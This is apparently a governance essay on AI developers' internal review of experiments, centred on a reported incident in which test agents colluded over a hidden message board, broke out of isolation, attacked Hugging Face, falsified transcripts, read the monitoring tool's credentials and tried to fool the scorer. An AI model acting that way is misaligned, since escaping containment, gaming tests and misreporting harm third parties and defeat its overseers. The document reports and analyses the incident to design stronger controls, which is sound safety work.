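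An AI developer could drift in the same way. Suppose a panel lets one agent test use an internal server that connects to the internet, because the deadline is close and the agent is weak. Nothing goes wrong, so the next team cites that test as a precedent, and by the tenth test people treat the server as part of the normal setup. Ten safe tests are weak evidence that the eleventh will be safe, especially if its agent is much more capable. The developer should count how often it grants each exception. After the third or fourth time, the class owner should either change the rule openly and explain why, or stop granting the exception.

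### The test of an early GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. The board had to review models above certain capability thresholds before their first release, according to Microsoft (2023), a document written for the British government's AI Safety Summit.

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told the New York Times he had been informed that Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without this board's approval, and that this version contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that Bing had run a small test with results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, though approval came later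 (Roose, 2024).

Those facts are established, but Kokotajlo also said that the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft's statement, as Roose quotes it, does not address this claim about the board. In one public report of strange behaviour, posted on Microsoft's support forum on November 23, 2022, a user in India wrote that a chatbot named Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, and it is not clear which model produced them. Semafor notes that Microsoft did not initially reveal that it had tested the chatbot in India.

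Nobody has explained publicly why the test went ahead. Someone may have deliberately skipped the board, or the engineers may have thought that a small test did not count as a first release. A developer can prevent that misunderstanding by defining release to include any test on people outside the company. There was also a respectable argument for testing early. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said of such products in 2023 that "You have to get it out and test it with people", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. This is a reason to review small tests quickly, but the test in India still needed review because it was an experiment on people.

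Microsoft's 2023 document lists GPT-4 among the models the board had reviewed. This is consistent with the later admission, because the board did eventually review the model. If the company had published the dates of the review and the first test on users, readers could have seen which came first.

### Disputes about launches at OpenAI

In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified that Sam Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. She said she did not believe him, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026). Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that an expert on nonprofit governance, paid by Musk's side, testified that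 a board cannot accept such conduct, but the expert was assuming that the lawyer's account was true. The judge later accepted a jury's advisory verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding as a nonprofit, so the dismissal does not settle whether a model skipped its review.

Whatever happened, a developer can easily prevent this kind of confusion by counting a waiver only if the person with authority to grant it has entered it in the same record as the approvals. Then nobody has to rely on a colleague's word that the lawyers agreed.

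A tight deadline can weaken a review even when nobody skips it. OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2024). An OpenAI representative acknowledged that the timing was tight but said the team had the full support of top executives. The Sun Journal reports that the team held dry runs for weeks, booked human testers in several cities, and agreed to launch an earlier version if the tests found anything alarming. This fallback was sensible because reviewers could report bad news without cancelling the launch. Research teams facing a conference deadline could likewise agree in advance on a safer experiment to run if reviewers refuse the first.

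### Google's review of sensitive papers

In 2020, Google began asking researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before working on certain topics, such as analysing faces or categorising people by race or gender. *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (Dave and Dastin, Reuters, 2020) draws on internal communications and interviews with researchers. Three employees said the policy started in June, but the reporters could not date the policy page. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Shortly before one paper was published, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide real challenges. Google declined to comment.

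The report appeared in the same month as a dispute over Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, where she had co-led the Ethical AI team. TechRadar's *Google tells its scientists to be more positive about AI* refers to her alleged firing after disagreements about her work. Google maintained that she had resigned.

There is good evidence that the extra review existed, since eight current and former employees said it came on top of Google's usual check for things like trade secrets. Its purpose is disputed. Google gave a reasonable justification on its page about the review, saying that seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Some of the topics, such as location data, do carry risks for other people. But the list Reuters obtained also included the oil industry, insurance and studies of bias in Google's own services, and for these the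 company's reputation seems at least as likely a concern as harm to others.

None of these reports shows that anyone avoided the review, but the case illustrates how a company can give researchers a reason to. If the same process protects the public from harm and the company from embarrassment, a researcher who objects to protecting the company's image may start hiding information relevant to public harm. An AI developer should keep its risk reviewers out of decisions about a paper's tone, and its public relations staff out of decisions about experiments.

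These cases involve tests on users, launches and papers. Direct public evidence about experiments inside AI laboratories is too scarce to support a good estimate of how often researchers there misdescribe a training run or start one early, so a developer that wants to know will have to measure it.

### How to detect avoidance

A cluster of projects just below a threshold is one sign that researchers are avoiding review. In the illustrative scheme, a series of runs needs a notice if it uses more than 10²⁰ operations. Suppose that over a year researchers certify 40 series that use between 90% and 100% of that threshold, and file notices for only 12 that use between 100% and 110%. If the threshold had no effect, the two numbers should be roughly equal, and the chance of a split at least this lopsided towards the lower band would be about one in 16,000.

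The limit is supposed to affect what researchers do, so one who shrinks an experiment to fit under it has complied, and the developer should be pleased. It is more worrying if the certified figure is too low or one series of experiments is presented as several. Software can look for these cases by grouping certificates that share the same code, data and starting weights. Five certificates for 4 × 10¹⁹ operations each are individually under the limit, but if they belong to one series, the total is twice the limit. A similar check works for capability scores, since a researcher may have cited only the lowest of several test results on file for a model.

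Late filings are easier to find, because the developer can compare the time of each notice with the time of the first run in the job logs. If 10 of 100 notices arrive more than a day late and eight of those come from one team, that team's manager may be tolerating lateness. If the 10 come from 10 different teams, the form is probably the cause.

Each audit begins by comparing logs with certificates, which finds work with no certificate and can also reveal old approvals that researchers have stretched to cover new work. The developer can list the models, datasets and environments that have run under each approval and read the longest lists first. In Marseille, 248 of the institute's publications had the same approval number, which anyone who sorted them by that number would have noticed.

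Logs are much less useful for detecting work that researchers have moved elsewhere or stopped. Possible signs include higher spending on outside computers after a new rule takes effect, and researchers abandoning more forms after learning which tier applies, though some of them will have sensibly redesigned their experiments.

An anonymous survey can cover avoidance that the logs don't record, and a method called randomised response protects people who answer honestly. Each researcher privately flips a coin, answers "yes" on heads, and tells the truth on tails, so a "yes" doesn't incriminate anyone. If 120 of 200 researchers answer "yes" when asked whether they have started an experiment before a required approval, about 100 of them did so because their coin landed heads. The other 20 were among the roughly 100 people who told the truth, which suggests a rate of 20%. The coin adds a lot of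 noise, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 34%, but that range is still narrow enough to distinguish a rare problem from a common one.

### Making review easier to accept

Shorter queues are worth having in any case, and if researchers avoid review because it is slow, they should also reduce avoidance. A developer can test this by promising one-day answers to half its teams, chosen at random, for three months. Suppose the share of notices filed late falls from 12% to 4% in those teams and stays at 12% in the others. Slow review would then explain about two-thirds of the late notices, and the developer would have to look for another cause of the rest.

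Researchers also need a way to challenge a decision. A second reviewer could hear appeals within two working days while the experiment stays on hold. The first reviewers are probably too strict if half of all appeals succeed. If no appeals succeed, researchers will stop appealing, and some will stop submitting experiments for review.

Reviewers should explain every refusal by stating the fact behind it and a change that would make the experiment acceptable. The developer can publish these explanations internally so that other teams learn the rule without being refused themselves, though it would have to omit some details, such as a weakness in the barriers around an agent. Publishing them would also expose inconsistent decisions, which may make reviewers uncomfortable.

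The amnesty for researchers who report their own certificate errors should extend to late starts. American aviation has long had a similar scheme, in which a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can generally avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days to a confidential programme run by NASA. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with a recent violation. An AI developer could give researchers a week to report a late start.

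The amnesty should protect the researcher, but the experiment should stop until a reviewer has looked at it. If late requests are approved on the same terms as timely ones while the work continues, people will learn that they lose nothing by asking late. The board that approved the India test afterwards may have given people that impression.

### The case for enforcement

Supporters of stricter enforcement can reply that much of this is too kind to researchers. The person who skips a review gets the result, the publication or the bonus, while other people bear most of the risk. Complaints about unfairness are also a convenient excuse, since a researcher can call any refusal arbitrary and any reviewer unqualified. A developer that loosens a rule after each complaint will end up with few rules. Shortening a review from three days to one might not stop someone who is willing to lie to avoid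 it.

The AI cases give this argument some support. Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down, which is the opposite of what frustrated researchers say about IRBs. If Murati's testimony is accurate, an executive got around a review by misreporting what the lawyers had said, and better forms would not have prevented that. Commercial pressure is a more likely explanation than resentment of a slow committee.

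Still, punishment does little about honest mistakes or standards that have drifted. Harsher penalties may also lead people to hide their mistakes more carefully if audits cannot yet find many violations. A reasonable order is therefore to fix slow answers and unclear questions first, offer an amnesty for past breaches, and then enforce the rules strictly against false statements and repeated late starts. Fixing the process first also makes it much harder for researchers who still evade review to blame the process.

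Penalties also have to apply to managers. If a manager sets a deadline that leaves no time for review and a researcher then starts without approval, suspending only the researcher doesn't address the cause. The developer could bar the manager's whole team from the lighter review tiers for a month, as NIH can do to an institution. The developer also needs someone who can act against executives, and at most companies only the board of directors has that power. Whenever an executive exempts an experiment or launch from review, the head of risk should therefore report it directly to the independent directors.

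## Keeping pre-approved classes valid as models improve

An experiment can become dangerous even when its researchers follow every rule, because whoever approved it may have had a weaker model in mind. This may have happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face during what the company calls "routine testing". OpenAI has published little about how it approved the tests. It was running ExploitGym, in which a model must find and exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release.

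*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

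### Which safeguards were off

OpenAI deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In its first disclosure of the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that these included its classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests about hacking.

OpenAI had other safeguards that it had not extended to these tests. Its monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but the company used them mainly on training runs and employees' coding agents. According to an employee cited in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default.

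A monitor that only read the agents' activity, without intervening, would barely have affected the measurement. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

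The agents also lacked the standard instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI gives its released models. In later tests, adding these made the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. An approval that names only the model therefore leaves out much of what determines the risk.

In the approval, a developer should list each missing safeguard with its own reason. Measuring a model's full ability is a good reason to remove a classifier, but not to leave the agents unmonitored. A reviewer who saw the two missing safeguards listed separately would have had a fair chance of noticing that this reason didn't justify the lack of monitoring.

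### The warnings before the attack

| Date | Warning | Who saw it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before the attack | Emails about poor monitoring of tests | Top executives | No new security measures, according to the employees who sent them |
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board |
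| June 27 | An alert that responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff | They advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | An outage, and signs that agents had taken control of a shared service | Incident responders | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |

The New York Times reported the emails, and Business Standard reprinted its report as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. The reporters had seen the messages, so this account is stronger than one that relies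 on memory.

By June 27, people at OpenAI had twice noticed the message board, but the leaders in charge of the July 5 response did not realize that it existed or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. The agents had a new message board by July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day.

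OpenAI concedes that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response, although warnings look clearer in hindsight and a large research cluster produces many alerts that turn out to be harmless. The June 27 alert is the hardest to excuse because the responders had already traced it to agents doing something the test did not allow.

### What is known about how OpenAI approved the tests

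OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly who approved the ExploitGym runs, or whether that approval covered one model or any model. It is also unclear whether anyone reconsidered the approval for the research model, or who agreed to the restart on July 7. "Routine" could mean that the tests had a standing approval, that someone cleared each one quickly, or that nobody thought they needed approval.

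The outside investigation did not settle this. Wijk and colleagues examined how the agents behaved from June 26 to July 13, and OpenAI's own investigation process was outside their scope. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) object that OpenAI decided who investigated and what the investigators saw.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI may reveal more. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the attorney general also accuses the company of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. No court has yet tested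 these allegations.

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests these powers were unclear in July.

### How an approval goes out of date

Suppose a panel approves a plan to "run ExploitGym in an isolated environment with the safety classifiers off" for a model that stops after an hour. The wording would also let a researcher test a model that continues for days and recruits other agents, even though the panel's decision was only about the first model.

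The decision rests on assumptions that the panel may never have written down. Several of them failed in July.

| Assumption | What happened | Check before renewing the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Agents work separately | About 1,200 of them exchanged messages | Give agents a reason to contact each other and see whether they manage it |
| The barriers hold | Agents reached the internet | Let the strongest available model attack the barriers |
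| A stuck agent gives up | 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were ones that no model had ever solved | Include impossible tasks and count how many agents stop |
| Transcripts are accurate | Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined | Compare transcripts with logs that agents can't reach |
| Monitoring is out of reach | Agents read credentials belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool | Try to reach the monitors from inside the test |

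The third row shows how a harmless feature of a test can become a hazard. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An impossible task wastes some computing time if the model soon gives up. The research model's agents rarely gave up, and those that reasoned longest were the main drivers of the attack. The falsification in the fourth row was all small in scale, so it is less alarming than it looks, but an auditor who relied on the transcripts could have missed it. The information about credentials in the last row comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

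OpenAI had tested the isolated environment and balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. The controls may well have been adequate for the models OpenAI had in mind.

The remedy is to write the assumptions into the approval as validity conditions. OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind, which requires reasoning monitors for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, the rule covers all tool use. The requirement takes effect as soon as a model reaches the threshold, even if no one remembers the old approval.

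### Capability ceilings and re-testing

A capability ceiling removes a model from a class when its test score gets too high. The test has to measure the ability that could make the class's pre-approval invalid. According to OpenAI, the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a ceiling based on size or training compute would not have distinguished them, even though the research model drove most of the attack.

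Some abilities are hard to measure. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without certain extra safeguards, which it said were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had no definitive way to assess the ability to work alone and relied on substitute tests and expert judgment. OpenAI may have been right about this model, but for a pre-approved class, a condition that nobody can measure properly should count as unmet, just as "unsure" counts as "yes" on the tier questions.

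A new model should therefore pass a short set of tests of its behaviour as well as its skill before it enters a class, even if its score on the main benchmark has hardly changed. OpenAI's later analysis of one training run behind the research model found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on, and that the run sometimes rewarded them. Tracking this would have given a developer reason to keep the model out of a class designed for its predecessors.

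Five kinds of change should lead to new tests:

- new weights, including a fine-tune of a model already in the class
- new tools or permissions
- a much larger budget for reasoning
- more agents running at once, or a new way for them to communicate
- a change to the environment or to a service it depends on

Only the first involves the model's weights, so a developer that re-tested only when it trained a new model would miss the other four, each of which could make an old model much more capable. Software could detect most of them by comparing a job's settings with the settings used when the class last passed.

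### How long an approval should last

An expiry date catches changes that nobody noticed. Suppose capability doubles every *T* months. After *t* months, the best model will be 2^(*t*/*T*) times as capable as today's. Let *H* be the safety margin, meaning how many times more capable a model would have to be before it could break the class. The margin runs out when 2^(*t*/*T*) equals *H*, which gives

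t = T × log₂(H)

| Safety margin | Capability doubles every 4 months | Capability doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 3 months |
| 4 | 8 months | 6 months |
| 8 | 12 months | 9 months |

Doubling the margin extends the approval by only one doubling time. A very wide margin is therefore a poor way to avoid renewals, because it excludes many useful models to gain a few extra months.

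METR publishes the best-known measurement of *T*. It tracks the length of software tasks that the best models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In January 2026, METR estimated that this length had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023, so a fourfold margin would last 8.6 months. Its earlier estimate, based on models since 2019, was about seven months, which would have given a margin of 14 months. The January figure is nearly a year old. If the doubling time has since fallen to three months, an approval set to last 8.6 months would run over two and a half months too long. The class owner should recheck *T* at every renewal.

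The formula needs a measure on which "twice as capable" means something. Task length is suitable because a four-hour task is four times as long as a one-hour task. Test scores are harder to interpret this way, since going from 40% to 80% may take a small or an enormous improvement. Software tasks are also an imperfect guide to other dangers, so if a class depends on models being bad at hacking, the developer should use a doubling time for hacking.

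Models also improve in jumps, whereas the formula is based on a smooth curve. If the next model is five times as capable as the current one, a fourfold margin is gone the day it arrives, even if the approval has seven months left. A class should therefore expire on its scheduled date or when a stronger model becomes available for use in it, whichever comes first. The owner can renew it the same day if the new model passes the tests.

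Poor elicitation, meaning a failure to bring out what a model can do, is a more serious problem because it makes the starting point wrong. If a model is really twice as capable as its test score suggests, a fourfold margin is only twofold, and when *T* is four months the approval should last four months instead of eight. If the model is four times as capable, there is no margin left. This is a realistic worry. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents on the message board reached several milestones that agents of similar ability working alone probably could not have reached, even in long runs, so testing one agent at a time would have understated what the group could do.

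A developer can allow for this by dividing *H* by its best guess at the size of the underestimate. The guess will be rough, so the result is better treated as the longest interval the developer can justify than as a safe one.

The formula matters most for classes that admit new models, such as one that covers whichever coding agent a team uses. A class limited to named old models stays valid longer because their weights don't change. A year may be reasonable for the small training runs in the earlier example, which have no tools or network access.

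### Suspending a class after a near miss

A near miss is an event in which a validity condition failed but nobody suffered serious harm, such as the message board incident in late May. A developer can have a near miss automatically suspend the class, so that no new experiment in it starts until someone has established what went wrong. Anyone on call should also be able to suspend a class, because a mistaken suspension delays work by a few days, which is much less harm than continuing by mistake can do.

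Lifting the suspension should be harder. Someone from the second line should record which assumption failed and what evidence suggests that it now holds. In early July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on July 7. The fixes showed that agents couldn't use those flaws again, but not that the same persistent model would fail to find others, which the next approval depended on. OpenAI could have got better evidence by letting the research model attack the rebuilt barriers under close monitoring before restarting thousands of agents.

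The people responding may also misunderstand what kind of failure occurred. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the incident mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A security team will naturally look for the weakness in the barrier, so someone who understands the model's training should also ask why the model was looking for weaknesses.

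Frequent suspensions would be tolerable if they were short. If a developer had 40 classes and suspended one for three days 80 times a year, it would lose 240 of 14,600 class-days, or 1.6%. The real burden would be heavier, because the suspended classes would tend to be the ones with the most interesting models. Even so, it would be less disruptive than the steps OpenAI took after July 20, when it blocked ExploitGym, shut down a whole family of models and cut network access across much of its research environment.

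Developers also need a record of near misses to know which rules are failing. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. OpenAI may have had incidents to include in such a record, since an employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while" and that the company always tried to patch them. Patching each escape separately can hide a trend, much as NASA's separate reviews of damaged seals did before the Challenger disaster.

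### Tracing shared assumptions

Suspending one class would not have been enough in May. The agents that first used the message board were in training runs, but those that attacked Hugging Face were in an evaluation. Suspending only the training runs would have left the ExploitGym evaluation running, even though both relied on the same service and the same assumption that agents could not communicate.

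A register solves this by linking each assumption to every class that depends on it. Suppose 12 of a developer's 40 classes assume that agents cannot reach the internet through an internal software service. When someone sees an agent do so, they mark the assumption as failed, and the cluster's admission check holds new jobs in all 12 classes. Without the register, someone would have to ask 40 class owners whether they were affected, and some owners would not know.

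The same failure can occur in different places. Fortune (2026) describes another case in which OpenAI's agents used an outside wiki as a message board to share tips on cheating in evaluations. A register organised only by software service would not have linked the two cases, because the wiki was unrelated to the internal service. Listing "agents can't communicate" as a separate assumption would have linked them.

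The register should also record which models descend from which. OpenAI reported that all workloads using the research model's family had been shut down by July 23, then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29. On July 19, a separate internal model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. A class can therefore stay unsafe after the model that caused the problem is gone, until someone cleans up the environment.

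Any register is limited to the assumptions people have noticed. Reviewers can extend it by asking what would have to be true for each approval to be safe, and by adding any assumptions that near misses reveal.

### Re-evaluation in frontier safety frameworks

AI developers already use triggers of this kind to decide when to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. Several early frameworks measured progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The European Union's code of practice instead requires updates to a model's safety report.

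| Framework | Trigger based on the model | Trigger based on time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Effective compute doubles | None |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Effective compute grows sixfold | Three months of progress in fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Effective compute grows fourfold | Six months of progress in fine-tuning and similar methods |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | The case for the model's safety is seriously weakened | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
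| Anthropic, February 2026 | New models also need assessment | A risk report every three to six months |

Later versions of the OpenAI and Google frameworks dropped these fixed multiples and leave more to the company's judgment. This avoids pointless testing when compute grows without a gain in ability, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company's testing is overdue.

If capability doubles every 4.3 months, as METR estimates, it would grow about 1.6-fold in three months and 2.6-fold in six. A six-month interval would therefore use up most of a threefold margin, even without a sudden jump in capability. That may be acceptable for a report about a released model, because continued use also tests the model. For a class of agent experiments with reduced safeguards, three months looks more sensible.

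### The EU's "similarly safe" models

Under the EU code, a developer can do less risk review for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. For example, it may not have to bring in outside evaluators or update its report every six months. The earlier model must normally have passed the full risk assessment, and the developer must know its design, abilities and safeguards well.

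The new model has to meet three conditions for each risk. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. Its scores on quick benchmarks must be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from negligible differences. And the developer must not know of any difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would increase the risk.

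An AI developer could use similar conditions to admit new models to a pre-approved class. If a team makes 30 minor fine-tunes of an approved model in a month, software could run the quick benchmarks on each and admit those that score no higher. As with FDA change plans, the comparison must always be with the model that reviewers originally assessed.

The third condition covers tendencies, where the July research model apparently differed most from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it applies only to differences the developer knows about. A company that had never measured how long its models persist at impossible tasks could honestly have called the two models similar. An internal version of the rule should therefore require a behavioural test as well as an absence of known problems.

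If the earlier model turns out not to be safe, the code gives the developer six months to find another suitable comparison or apply the full requirements. This is reasonable for a product with millions of users, which is hard to withdraw overnight. Inside a research cluster, the developer can pause new experiments at once, and six months would be longer than the sequence from the first message board to the lawsuit's opening investigation. The code also focuses on models that companies put on the market, so it may not cover a prototype that nobody plans to release.

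### Continuously updated safety cases

A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Engineers traditionally write it before the system enters service and revise it after major changes. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues propose keeping the argument connected to live measurements. They break it into claims that software can check, and attach an indicator with a limit to each important claim. When an indicator crosses its limit, the software shows which parts of the argument no longer hold, so that people can review those parts first.

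For a class of cyber tests, one claim might be that no model in the class can get through the barriers. The indicator for this claim could be the number of times the developer's strongest model escapes in weekly attacks on the barriers, with a limit of zero. A single escape would then suspend every class whose argument contains that claim. This would combine the validity conditions with the register of shared assumptions.

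The proposal is more convincing for known risks than for new ones. An indicator for communication between agents would have detected the message board in May, but only if someone had thought to include it. Building and maintaining a full safety case would be far too much work for fine-tuning a small model. A developer could reserve this method for a few standing approvals for frontier agents, and give ordinary classes a one-page list of conditions with an owner and an expiry date.

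### The burden of frequent renewal

Suppose renewing a class takes four hours. Renewing 40 classes every six months would take 320 hours a year. Renewing them every month would take 1,920 hours, roughly a full-time job, and the owner would probably start approving renewals without reading them. That would be worse than reading them every six months, because each class would have a recent approval date even though nobody had examined it.

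Better triggers for re-testing reduce the need for short expiry dates. If software re-tests a class whenever its model, tools or environment change, the expiry date is needed only for problems the software missed. Owners should spread expiry dates over the year and warn researchers a month ahead. Experiments already running when a class expires can usually finish, unless the owner has found that a condition no longer holds.

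OpenAI's executives would have been right to say in July that stopping tests delays releases. But the training pause OpenAI announced in August shows how long the delay can become if problems build up. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training as well. A two-day check in June might have led to less delay overall, though nobody can be sure it would have found the problem.

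### When to loosen a class

Rules that can only tighten will eventually cover a great deal of harmless work. NIH relaxed its rules as evidence of safety accumulated, and an AI developer should expect to do the same for old models. At each renewal, the owner should check which conditions have stopped only harmless experiments since the previous renewal.

The best reason to loosen the restrictions on a class is new evidence about one of its assumptions, which is much stronger than the evidence from a year without accidents. For example, if a frontier model has tried for three months to break out of an environment and failed, a much weaker model needs fewer restrictions there.

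A developer may also want to loosen a class because anyone can now download an equally capable model. This is a good reason to relax protection of the weights, since a thief would gain little from them. It is not a reason to relax containment, because an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not its weights are public.

The owner can loosen a class in stages. An experiment that used to need prior approval could first move to notice at start for three months, while reviewers read every notice. If they find nothing they would have refused, it can become pre-approved with a new expiry date. If the owner changes one condition at a time, reviewers can tell which change caused a problem. Suspensions also need a deadline, because a class suspended in a hurry may otherwise stay closed for years if nobody is responsible for reopening it.
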